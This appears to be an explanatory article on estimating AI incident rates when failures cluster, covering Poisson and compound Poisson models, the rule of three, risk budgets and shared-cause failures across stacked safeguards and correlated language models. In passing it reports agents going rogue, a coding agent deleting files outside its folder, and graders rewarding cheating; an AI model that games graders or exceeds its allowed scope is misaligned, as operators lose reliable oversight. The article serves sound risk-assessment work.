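# Estimating AI incident risk when failures cluster and trigger one another

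## Incident counts, rates and what independence assumes

AI incident risk is how likely AI systems in use are to cause harm or break limits their operators have set, and on what scale. Developers, insurers and regulators can estimate it by counting failures, dividing by the amount of use and projecting the result forward, much as engineers do for a pump. This method usually treats each failure as independent of the rest, but AI failures tend to cluster, because many products rely on one model or one supplier and because one failure can set off others. Clustering affects how much people can learn from a record of past incidents and how large a risk budget (the amount of failure an operator decides in advance to tolerate) has to be. Statisticians have two tools for such data. The extremal index measures how extreme events cluster, and the Hawkes process models events that each temporarily raise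 the rate of further ones. Both build on the simpler theory of independent events.

### What counts as one incident

Definitions of an AI incident differ mainly in whether harm has to occur. The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and classes a near miss as a "hazard". Aviation counts a cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out as an incident, and calls it an accident if it burns someone (AI Incident Database, *Defining an “AI Incident”*). For estimating a rate, it is enough to define an incident broadly as an event in which an AI system's behaviour leads to harm or breaks a stated limit whose breaches its operator counts. A support chatbot that reveals one customer's address to another has caused an incident. So has a coding agent that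 deletes files outside its assigned folder, if the operator counts such deletions.

The definition of failure can change the rate a great deal. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) put 90 prompts to several language models, collected 9,000 answers from each, and scored them under three definitions of failure. The narrowest counted only harmful answers, the next added failures to refuse, and the broadest added gibberish. Google's Gemma failed to refuse in about 14% of its answers and produced almost no gibberish, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish about 6% of the time. How the two models compare therefore depends partly on which failures the operator counts.

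An incident count also depends on where one incident stops and the next begins. Perset and Aranda allow "a series of events" to count as a single incident, so a week of bad answers from one faulty update might be one incident or ten thousand. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database, a public archive built largely from news reports, for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, covering two conversations. For 2025 they found 12 entries, six times as many, which they judged to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, at least five thousand times as many.

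### Exposure and rate

An incident count is hard to interpret without knowing the exposure, the amount of use over which the incidents occurred. Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". Depending on the system, it might be measured in queries, sessions, miles or days. The incident rate is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure. A chatbot with 4 incidents in 2 million conversations has an estimated rate of 2 per million. If it later handles 50 million conversations a month and the rate stays the same, its operator can expect about 100 incidents a month.

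Self-driving cars show why it matters to divide incident counts by use. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared incidents in the AI Incident Database with the autonomous miles that companies reported to California's motor vehicle department. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly count stayed roughly flat while incidents per million miles drifted downward. The decline could be due to chance (p = 0.27), but a flat count during a large expansion in driving gives no sign that the cars got worse. Few other AI products have a comparable public record of use, so a rise in their incident counts could reflect a higher rate, more use, or more thorough reporting.

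### The Poisson process

The standard model of independent incidents is the Poisson process, in which incidents arrive at an average rate λ (lambda) and past incidents do not change the chance of the next one. Suppose a company's coding agent causes an average of 0.5 incidents a week (λ = 0.5). What is the chance that the next T weeks pass without an incident?

Cut the T weeks into m very short slices. The chance of an incident in any one slice is about λT/m, so the chance that the slice stays clean is 1 − λT/m. Because the slices are independent, the chance that all of them stay clean is the product:

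(1 − λT/m)^m

As the slices get shorter and m grows, this product approaches

P(no incident in T) = exp(−λT).

With λ = 0.5 incidents per week and T = 4 weeks, the probability of no incidents is exp(−2), or about 0.14. Roughly one four-week stretch in seven will be free of incidents even though the agent has not improved. The calculation relies on independence only when multiplying the probabilities of no incident in each time slice.

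Over a window of length T, a Poisson process produces λT incidents on average, and the variance of the count is also λT. The dispersion index, which is the variance of incident counts divided by their mean, is therefore a simple check for clustering. It equals 1 for a Poisson process and exceeds 1 when incidents cluster. For example, two chatbots might each cause 20 incidents in ten weeks. If the first has weekly counts of 1, 3, 2, 0, 4, 2, 1, 4, 3 and 0, the mean and variance are both 2, so the index is 1. If the second has counts of 0, 0, 1, 0, 14, 3, 0, 0, 2 and 0, the mean is still 2 but the variance is 17, so the index is 8.5.

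Ten weekly counts from a true Poisson process can easily give an index of dispersion anywhere from about 0.3 to 2, so a value of 1.6 on a short record is no evidence of clustering. The index also depends on the length of the counting window. A ten-day burst will barely raise it for hourly counts but will raise it clearly for monthly ones.

### The rule of three

Operators often have no incidents to count. A new agent has run for a month and nothing has gone wrong, and someone wants to know how high its incident rate could still be. The formula for a clean period gives an answer. Find the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

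exp(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/T.

By the rule of three, observing no incidents in exposure T gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of about 3/T. For thirty days without an incident, the bound is 0.1 incidents a day, or one every ten days. If the rate were higher than that, a month without incidents would have had less than about a 5% chance of happening. The actual rate could be far lower, so the bound is not an estimate of it.

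The rule came into AI safety from medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed it to surgeons who were reporting series of operations with no deaths, and gave the bound as 3 divided by the number of patients, for series of more than 30. The rule's origin is obscure, though *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces discussion of it in medical journals back to 1975. Strictly, patients and days call for different formulas, because patients are separate trials and days are continuous exposure. The drug-safety paper *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends the binomial distribution for a number of patients and the Poisson for patient-years. When events are rare, the two give almost the same bound, so the same rule works for test prompts and for days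 of operation.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests in which evaluators try to provoke a model into harmful output. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% with a 5% chance of error takes 299 prompts without a failure. AdvBench, a common test set of 520 prompts, is large enough for that but too small for much rarer harms. If a model passes all 520 prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/520, or about 0.6%, which still allows nearly 5,800 failures per million similar requests. Bounding the rate at one in a million would take about three million prompts without a failure.

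Kaur states that all this assumes the trials are approximately independent. Suppose the 520 prompts were really 52 requests, each worded ten ways, and a model that resisted one wording always resisted the other nine. The clean score would look the same, but the test would contain only 52 independent trials, and the bound would be about 6%, ten times looser.

### Two assumptions that people confuse

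The model so far has two separate assumptions, that the rate is constant and that past incidents do not change the chance of future ones. Critics of a Poisson estimate often object to the first assumption when the second is the problem.

The distinction is easiest to state in terms of intensity, the event rate at a particular moment given everything that has happened so far. Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, point out that a process remains Poisson if its intensity varies with time, as long as the intensity does not depend on past events. For example, a chatbot with four times as many users at noon as at midnight will cause more incidents at noon, but in such a process an incident at 11:55 does not change the rate expected at 12:00. Reliability engineers routinely use this varying-rate version. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally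 Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, cite its use for disengagements in self-driving tests, when the automated system gives up control.

The formulas need little change if the rate varies over time. Λ, the rate added up over the whole window, replaces λT, and the chance of a window without an incident becomes exp(−Λ). The rule of three still bounds the average rate over the period observed, but the operator can no longer assume that the bound holds afterward. Thirty days without an incident in August limit August's average rate, but an update on September 1 may change the rate. If past incidents affect future ones, the problem is more basic, because the slices are no longer independent and the multiplication that produced the formula is no longer valid.

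Laub and colleagues note that a process is Poisson only if its accumulated rate is a fixed, non-random function of time. Suppose an update introduces a hidden fault on an unknown day, and no incident causes another. The incident rate then depends on when the fault arrived, so it is random and the process is not Poisson. Three incidents on Tuesday are evidence that the fault is present, and a sensible forecaster will raise the forecast for Wednesday. Clustered incidents therefore do not by themselves prove that one failure triggered the next.

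### Four ways incidents come to look bunched

- A shared cause is one fault or shock that makes several systems or safeguards fail at about the same time. Dense fog, which Pan and colleagues list among the conditions that spoil camera images, can impair every self-driving car in a city during the same hour.
- Triggering means that an incident raises the chance of later incidents. Pan and colleagues describe a noisy camera image that leads a car's software to miss an object, after which the missed object leads to an error in the car's estimate of where things are on the road.
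- A changing rate or amount of use crowds incidents into the busiest or most dangerous periods. Abraham and colleagues link one stretch of higher risk in California to the robotaxi company Cruise, whose arrival in 2022 sped up deployment there until it left the market after an October 2023 incident in which one of its cars reportedly struck and dragged a pedestrian.
- Bunched discovery or reporting places incidents from different dates in the record together. OpenAI released six reports of misbehaving agents at once in September 2026, the first under a new disclosure policy, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026).

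One record can fit several of these at once. Forlini reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that OpenAI's list had grown to 19 cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The four newest had all happened in June, and OpenAI had not known of three of them until August or September. The disclosures cluster in the autumn because of the company's publishing schedule, but it is harder to explain why the incidents themselves cluster in May and June. The company may have run more agents in those months or searched those months' logs more closely, or the agents may have shared a flaw from training. Earlier incidents may also have triggered later ones. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who argues that when an automated grader overlooks cheating and rewards it, "such cheats become more likely next time". Monthly figures for how many times agents were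 run, and how many of those runs the company checked, would help to separate these explanations.

Reporting can also inflate the dispersion index. Abraham and colleagues found variances 12 to 14 times the mean in their data on self-driving cars and deepfakes, far above the Poisson value of 1. For the cars, that figure cannot describe separate incidents. They recorded 75 incidents in 128 months, an average of 0.6 a month, and never more than four in one month. With that average and maximum, the variance can be at most about 3.4 times the mean. The higher figure most likely describes the 565 media reports, between seven and eight per incident. If many newspapers cover a single crash, a count of articles will show a cluster. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, similarly warns that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, so a new monitoring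 tool can produce a burst of recorded incidents with no change in behaviour.

### Across systems and over time

Incidents can cluster across many systems at the same time or over time within a single system. For example, if 100 hospitals use the same transcription model and each averages one incident a month, the monthly total averages 100. If all the incidents are independent, the standard deviation of that total is 10.

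Now suppose that the hospitals' counts rise and fall together slightly, with a correlation of 0.05 between any two of them in the same month. Each hospital's own record can still be perfectly Poisson, with an index of 1, and a safety officer who looks only at local logs will find nothing unusual. For K such systems with correlation ρ, the dispersion index of the total is

1 + (K − 1)ρ,

which here comes to about 6. The standard deviation of the monthly total rises from 10 to about 24.

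Dependence over time produces a different pattern within a hospital. If the model writes a false entry into a patient's file, reads it back the next day and repeats the mistake in new notes, one error becomes a run of errors at that hospital, while the other 99 are unaffected. If each hospital's monthly counts have an index of 6 and the hospitals are independent of one another, the total also has an index of 6, because both means and variances add across independent hospitals. An analyst who saw only the monthly totals for all 100 hospitals could not tell the two situations apart.

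Runs of errors within hospitals and correlation between hospitals have different effects as the number of hospitals grows. When runs of errors are confined to each hospital, the standard deviation falls from 24% of the monthly total to about 8% with 1,000 hospitals, because bad weeks at one hospital offset quiet weeks at another. With the correlation of 0.05 between hospitals, it stays near 23% however many hospitals are added. Both can occur together, as when a faulty update reaches every hospital on Monday and each one copies its own errors forward for the rest of the week.

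## What clustering does to a rate estimate and to a risk budget

Suppose a company lets a coding agent carry out 12,000 tasks a year and decides to tolerate 12 incidents. The incidents might come about once a month, or in three bad weeks with several in each. The budget and the long-run average are 12 a year either way. But clustering greatly affects how the company judges whether the agent is within budget, when the agent can take on more work, and how many engineers to have on call.

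### How AI risk budgets are written

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a proposed system for monitoring AI in use, define risk as expected harm: the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, then added up. They divide the risk among an AI system's data, its hardware and its models, and give each part its own limit. The total budget is the sum:

B = B(data) + B(hardware) + B(models).

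The coding company might allow 4 incidents a year from bad data, 2 from hardware faults and 6 from the model's own mistakes. Banerjee and Raju treat the split as bookkeeping and do not claim that the parts fail independently. If two parts cause harm only in combination, the operator's rating procedure has to assign that harm to one of them.

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, sets a "failure budget" per 1,000 requests. Critical failures count as 3, high-severity ones as 2, medium as 1 and low as 0.5. The limit is 1 weighted failure per 1,000 requests for uses such as credit decisions and medical triage, 5 for customer service, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. The operator then works out how much of the budget is gone:

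utilisation = (weighted failures per 1,000 requests ÷ budget) × 100%.

The status is "healthy" below 50%, "elevated" from 50% to 80%, "warning" from 80% to 100%, and "breached" above 100%. The strictest limit allows the coding agent 12 medium-severity incidents a year across its 12,000 tasks.

Bajaj's example of a credit system miscalculates the share of the budget used. The system has one critical and one high-severity failure in 100,000 requests, for a weighted total of 5. The paper reports this as 50% of the budget, or "warning", but the formula gives 5%, which is "healthy". The formula also counts only the failures that someone notices. Of the 36 incidents Bajaj traced to verifiable public records, 53% were silent, meaning they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review.

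A third approach, from Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, budgets in terms of loss:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity.

If the coding agent fails on 1% of tasks, 10% of those failures get past its controls, and each of these costs $5,000 to clean up, the expected loss is $5 a task. Over a year of 12,000 tasks, the expected total is 12 incidents and $60,000. Srivastava requires users of the formula to disclose dependencies, shared-cause failures, heavy tails and underreporting. The disclosure does not change the $60,000, so readers still have to work out what the dependence affects.

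Some newer proposals treat the budget as a balance that agents draw down as they work. In *Insuring Every Action* (2026), software prices each action before the agent takes it and allows it only if the remaining reserve covers the price. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) keeps one shared balance for irreversible actions across a fleet of agents. In its tests, local checks approved every action, but the fleet still exceeded its limit by up to 48 times. The shared balance kept the fleet within the limit in every run where actions were charged correctly. The paper leaves open how to set prices that account for dependence between actions.

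### Developers' tolerances and aviation's one in a billion

All of these formulas need someone to choose a number for the acceptable risk. The companies that build the most capable models publish safety frameworks, which are policies for handling catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 of these frameworks for the risk-management group SaferAI. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and none combined a severity with a probability. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For misuse, xAI set its threshold at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Neither company said how likely such an outcome could be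 before it became unacceptable, so the same wording could be used by a company that accepts a one-in-ten chance or one that accepts only one in a million.

xAI also has thresholds with rates in them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), its models must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. These are benchmark scores, which do not take account of exposure. A model that answers 4% of restricted queries would pass. If real queries resembled the test, that could mean 40 dangerous answers a day or one a year, depending on how many people ask.

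Civil aviation sets limits on failure rates per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness cites European rules for the strictest class of vertical take-off aircraft, which limit catastrophic failures to one in a billion flight hours and minor failures to one in a thousand. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US regulator's guidance on aircraft systems, covers how to calculate an average probability per flight hour. Engineers calculate the catastrophic failure rate from the failure rates of parts, because confirming it by flying would require three billion hours without a catastrophe under the rule of three.

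Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the US aviation regulator, not individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers mostly set their own limits, based on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for extra safeguards or a halt. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often leave out, or only imply, any method for adding separate risks into a total. This also matters legally, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear.

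### Which formulas need independence

Averages add up whether or not incidents are independent. If the coding agent's data, hardware and models cause an average of 4, 2 and 6 incidents a year, the average total is 12, even if one faulty update tends to set off all three kinds. Srivastava makes the same point about expected losses, and adds that "dependence matters for everything beyond the mean". The three-part loss formula doesn't require incidents to be independent either, because its second factor is conditional on the first.

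*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) gives an earlier version of that formula, which assumes that the chance of failure does not depend on how much authority the operator gives the system. This independence assumption can hold even when incidents cluster heavily. R-BED drops it by measuring every factor for the system as configured.

Besides averages, CENTRY offers a guarantee about staying within budget, which also holds when failures are dependent. It adds up the chances of a violation. Suppose each of the three parts has a 1% chance of exceeding its limit this month. The chance that at least one of them does so is then at most 3%. If the parts fail independently, the chance is exactly 2.97%. If one shared fault always pushes all three over the limit together, the chance is only 1%, but every breach then involves all three parts. The bound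 holds in both cases, but it doesn't measure how bad a breach will be.

Adding the chances is also demanding, because three parts over twelve months give 36 chances, and keeping their sum below 5% means they must average less than about 0.14% each. An operator who estimates these small probabilities by fitting a Poisson process to past incidents has assumed independence after all. Banerjee and Raju require the probabilities to be well calibrated and allow an extra margin for interactions between the parts. They say that for complex systems, operators may have to estimate this margin instead of assuming it is small.

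The rule of three assumes independent trials, as Srivastava notes for its equivalent in R-BED. Multiplying the failure probabilities of several safeguards likewise assumes that they fail independently. Bajaj's utilisation percentage describes what has happened so far without assuming independence, but an operator who reads "healthy" as a forecast is relying on that assumption.

### What a quiet quarter is worth

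Now suppose the coding agent runs exactly at its budget. In one version its 12 incidents a year arrive singly, as a Poisson process. In the other, clusters arrive as a Poisson process at a rate of 3 a year, each with 4 incidents on average, and each is over within a few days. A quarter then brings an average of 3 single incidents or 0.75 clusters. The chance of no incidents at all is

singly: exp(−3) ≈ 0.05

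in clusters: exp(−0.75) ≈ 0.47.

A quarter with no incidents would be surprising in the first case, but in the second it happens nearly half the time, even though the agent is using its whole risk budget.

A quarter without incidents should reassure the company less if incidents cluster. Suppose the company starts out thinking that two rates are equally likely, 12 incidents a year or a safer 3. If incidents arrive singly, a quiet quarter is about 9.5 times as likely at the safer rate, and the company should be 90% confident that the agent is safer. If they come in clusters of 4 on average, a quiet quarter is only 1.8 times as likely at the safer rate, and confidence should rise from 50% to 64%. That is some evidence, but hardly enough to justify giving the agent access to the production database.

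Clustering changes the rule of three in the same way. If incidents are independent, a quarter with no incidents bounds the rate at 3 ÷ 0.25, or 12 a year, with 95% confidence. That equals the budget, so one such quarter is just enough to show that the agent is within it. With clustering, the rule bounds the number of clusters at 12 a year. At 4 incidents per cluster, this allows up to 48 incidents a year, four times the budget. The company would need a full year with no incidents to lower the bound to 12 incidents a year.

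Even the bound of 48 assumes that clusters average 4 incidents. A company with no recorded incidents can't measure that average, so it has to take it from an earlier version of the agent or from similar systems. If clusters actually average 10 incidents, the bound is 120.

Software reliability researchers have worried about correlated failures for longer than people in AI have. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can produce "dangerously optimistic reliability claims". Its companion, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), argues that an assessor should often have at least some doubt about independence. Both use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor commits to a few defensible beliefs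 and works out the least favourable conclusion they allow. This method suits an operator who suspects clustering but cannot measure it.

Status labels have the same weakness as clean records. The coding agent's budget for the quarter is 3 medium-severity incidents in 3,000 tasks, and under Bajaj's bands it counts as "healthy" if it causes none or one. An agent that averages exactly 3 incidents a quarter has a 20% chance of a "healthy" quarter if incidents arrive singly, and a 56% chance if they arrive in clusters whose sizes follow a geometric distribution (explained below).

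### The variance of clustered counts

When incidents occur, clustering makes the company's estimate of their rate less precise. The standard model is the compound Poisson process, in which clusters arrive as a Poisson process and each contains a random number of incidents.

Let K be the number of clusters in a period, with mean Λ. Let each cluster have a random size with mean m and variance v, independent of the other sizes and of K. The total number of incidents, N, is the sum of the sizes, so its mean is Λm.

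N varies for two reasons. Given exactly k clusters, their sizes still vary, which gives N a variance of kv. Averaged over K, this is Λv. The number of clusters varies too. Each extra cluster adds m incidents on average, and K has variance Λ because it is a Poisson count, so this contributes m²Λ. Adding the two gives

Var(N) = Λv + Λm² = Λ(v + m²).

Dividing by the mean, Λm, gives the dispersion index:

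D = (v + m²)/m = m + v/m.

If every cluster contains exactly 4 incidents, v is zero and the index is 4. Real clusters will differ in size. Suppose that after each incident there is a 3-in-4 chance that the cluster continues with another one and a 1-in-4 chance that it ends. The sizes then follow a geometric distribution with mean 4 and variance 12, so the index is 4 + 12/4 = 7. (The rule only describes the sizes. It does not mean that one incident causes the next, and a Hawkes process has a different distribution of sizes.)

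The index of 7 also means that an incident picked at random from the company's log belongs to a cluster of 7 incidents on average. This is higher than the average cluster size of 4 because larger clusters contain more incidents, so each is more likely to be the one picked from.

For the coding agent, the yearly count still averages 12, but its variance rises from 12 to 84 and its standard deviation from about 3.5 to about 9.2. A rate estimated from one year of data therefore has a standard error about 2.6 (√7) times as large as the Poisson formula gives.

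How much the counts vary depends on the spread of cluster sizes as well as their mean. Suppose 97% of clusters are single incidents and 3% contain 101. The mean is still 4, and the chance of a quiet quarter is still 47%, but the index of dispersion is now about 77. At 3 clusters a year, a cluster of 101 occurs about once in eleven years. Even with perfect records, the company would have a 40% chance of not seeing one in a decade. Its log would then contain only isolated incidents, about 3 a year, with no sign of clustering.

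### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent incidents that would give an equally precise estimate. For n incidents with dispersion index D, it is n/D. The coding agent has 12 incidents in a typical year and a dispersion index of 7, so its effective sample size is 12/7, or about 1.7. This is smaller than its number of clusters, 3, because 3 clusters are too few to estimate the usual cluster size precisely.

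Estimating a rate with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 independent incidents. At 12 incidents a year, the company would have that many in a little over eight years. With an index of 7, it would need 700 incidents, which would take 58 years, and it will presumably have changed the model before then.

Clustering also makes comparisons between periods less precise. Suppose the agent causes 24 incidents one year and 12 the next, after an update. If incidents are independent, the drop of 12 is 2 standard errors, and many analysts would accept that the update helped. With an index of 7 in both years, the same drop is less than 0.8 of a standard error, and one cluster more or fewer could easily account for it.

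If the company has had no incidents, it should divide its exposure by the mean cluster size, here 4, because all that matters is whether any cluster started. For an estimated rate, it should divide the number of incidents by 7, because variation in cluster size adds further noise. With the rare giant clusters, the first divisor is still 4, but the second is 77.

Tests before release have an effective sample size too. If n test prompts come in groups of b, and any two results in the same group have correlation ρ, the sample size for estimating a failure rate is roughly

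n / (1 + (b − 1)ρ).

The 520 prompts in the earlier example, which were 52 requests each worded ten ways, are the extreme case of ρ = 1 and count as only 52 independent prompts. If ρ were 0.3, they would count as about 140. Even a tiny correlation matters when groups are large. If 30 templates each produce 100 prompts, and the correlation within each group is 0.01, which few evaluators would notice, the denominator is 1.99 and the 3,000 prompts count as only about 1,500.

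### Errors in both directions

Assuming that incidents are independent does not always make a system look safer than it is. The table compares two agents that both average 12 incidents a year, with cluster sizes that follow a geometric distribution.

| Over one year | Incidents arrive singly | Three clusters a year, averaging 4 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of incidents | 12 | 12 |
| Chance of at least one incident in a given month | 63% | 22% |
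| Chance of more than 12 incidents | 42% | 40% |
| Chance of more than 24 incidents | 0.07% | 10% |
| Chance that some quarter has 10 or more | 0.4% | 32% |

Someone who wrongly assumes that incidents are independent will expect at least one in most months, but about four months in five have none. They will also consider a quarter with 10 incidents nearly impossible, though such a quarter occurs about one year in three.

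Clustering slightly lowers the chance of exceeding the annual budget of 12 incidents, but it makes overruns larger. A board that asks only how likely each agent is to exceed the budget will get nearly the same answer for both, and will miss that the agent with clustered incidents has a 10% chance of having more than 24 in a year.

Which of these numbers matters depends on the decision. The company needs only the average to set aside money for an ordinary year's clean-up or to divide a budget among teams, and it can ignore clustering once it has a good estimate of that average. Before promising a customer a month without incidents, it needs the chance of at least one, which it would overestimate if it assumed independence. Before expanding the agent's permissions after a trial, it needs the upper bound from the clean record, and assuming independence would make that bound too low. The choice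 between two versions of the agent depends on the standard error. The number of engineers on call, the size of a cash reserve, the limit on an insurance policy and the alarm levels all depend on the worst period.

A company's average loss can matter little when a single incident nearly exhausts its capital, as happened to Knight Capital, an American trading firm. In August 2012 it deployed software with an error that reactivated old code, and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Another company later acquired it. Srivastava and Sah use the case to illustrate their formula. They set the $440 million equal to an expected loss and work backwards to a 98% chance of failure for each deployment. But an average cannot be worked out from one actual loss, because the firm could have lost the same amount that morning even if only one deployment in a thousand went wrong.

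Srivastava deals with the worst period separately, through what R-BED calls stressed loss. The operator writes down a severe but plausible scenario, including the failure of a component that several systems share, and asks whether the organisation could withstand it. The scenario needs no probability, which helps when a few years of incidents provide too little data to estimate one. Any system with authority to act at scale must have at least one such scenario on file, even if its expected loss is low. For the coding agent, the scenario might be three clusters of 10 incidents in a single month. At $5,000 per incident, they would cost $150,000, two and a half times the expected annual loss.

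## How a shared cause makes many AI systems fail together

Developers often protect an AI system with several safeguards in a row, so that if one misses a dangerous action, another can still stop it. A coding agent might have a filter on its instructions, a limit on which files it can change, a second model that reviews its work, an automatic test suite and a person who approves each release. Suppose each of these five layers misses 1% of dangerous actions. If they miss independently, the chance that all five miss the same action is

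0.01^5 = 0.0000000001,

or one in ten billion. Nobody could confirm this by testing, because the rule of three would require thirty billion dangerous actions without a joint miss. The figure rests entirely on the multiplication, and even a little dependence between the layers can make it wrong by a factor of millions.

### The beta-factor model

Safety engineers in the nuclear and process industries have the same problem with backup equipment, and they usually handle it with the beta-factor model. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, credit the model to Fleming and note that it is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics. It splits each component's failure rate λ into an independent part and a part that comes from events that take out the whole group:

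λ = λ(independent) + λ(shared), with β = λ(shared)/λ.

β is therefore the fraction of a component's failures that strike every component at once. For n layers that each miss a dangerous action with probability p, the chance that all of them miss it is roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)^n.

With five layers, p = 1% and β = 5%, the first term is 0.0005 and the second is less than one in ten billion. The stack fails about 5 times in 10,000, five million times as often as it would if the layers failed independently.

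Extra layers barely help because they only shrink the second term. Two layers bring the failure probability down to 5.9 in 10,000, and the other three lower it only to 5.0 in 10,000. Halving β would help far more, because it would halve the failure probability.

Lagos and Ávila give typical values of β between 1% and 10% for well-designed backup equipment, and higher values where components share their environment, design or maintenance. These ranges may not apply to AI safeguards. Two reviewers that run on the same language model share most of their design, and if β were 50%, the stack would fail on 50 of every 10,000 dangerous actions. A company has to count joint misses to measure β, and at β = 5% it would see only about five in every 10,000 dangerous actions.

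### How many systems fail at once

Many shared causes affect only some of the systems exposed to them, but the beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause affects them all. Measurements on pairs of systems are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

Suppose 30 companies build products on one AI model, and each averages one incident a year. In one scenario, the group has about 15 isolated incidents a year, plus a fault that hits all 30 products every two years on average. In another, there are no isolated incidents, but an average of two faults a year each hit any given product with a 50% chance, so about 15 products fail each time. In both scenarios, half of each company's incidents also hit any given other company, and the yearly total averages 30. The total's dispersion index (its variance divided by its mean) is also 15.5 in both, because the variance of a total depends only on the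 individual variances and the correlations between pairs.

The rare total failures take down all 30 products together about once every two years, leaving customers with nothing to switch to. If failures are instead frequent and partial, roughly half the suppliers keep working during a fault, and the chance that a fault hits every product is about one in a billion.

Lagos and Ávila compare several standard models of shared failure, all set to the same dependence between pairs. In a system of 30 components where half of each component's failures also strike any given other component, the first failure event takes out between 1.94 and 15 components on average, depending on the model. When the shared fraction is 5%, the range is 1.05 to 1.91. The all-or-nothing model gives the lowest averages because nearly all its events are isolated failures, so a low average number of failures per event can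 still come with a risk of total failure. The comparison is purely mathematical, and finding out which model fits a given group of AI systems requires records of real events.

### Shared mistakes across language models

Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits how much using models from different companies can reduce shared failures. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

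Some of this agreement would arise without any link between the models, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. The 60% figure measures how often the models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so it is not a beta factor.

Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after accounting for company and architecture. A buyer who picks the two best models from two different companies may therefore get models whose errors are less independent than expected. If the pattern has continued since 2025, today's much more accurate models share even more of their errors.

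Shared errors also distort incident counts when one model grades another. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it checks will mark the wrong answer correct. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company.

They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If every firm ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% (0.75^20) would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those rejections may have been correct, since firms that agreed perfectly about who was best would leave 75% of applicants without an interview.

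In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to predict which models will fail together. They collected about 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, then compressed the answers of each pair of models together. Texts with similar patterns compress to a smaller file together, so the file size measures how similar the two models' writing is. They then removed the part of this measure that came only from how often each character appeared.

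Next they tested the same models on ten benchmarks and measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer. Their baseline accounted for how often the other 36 models chose each wrong answer, which avoids the main weakness of a random-guessing baseline. Pairs whose writing differed more shared fewer failures, with an average rank correlation of −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly different from zero on only four. Excess agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different, so even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would explain.

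A correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks. The study is also observational and covers only pairs of models. Tieman and Markou leave open whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group more reliable.

The strongest overlap in failures comes from an experiment with two copies of one model. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another and scored the results with fixed rules instead of a model. When both agents ran on the same Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. If the two copies fail equally often, then when one fails, the other also fails about 95% of the time, so a second copy adds almost no protection.

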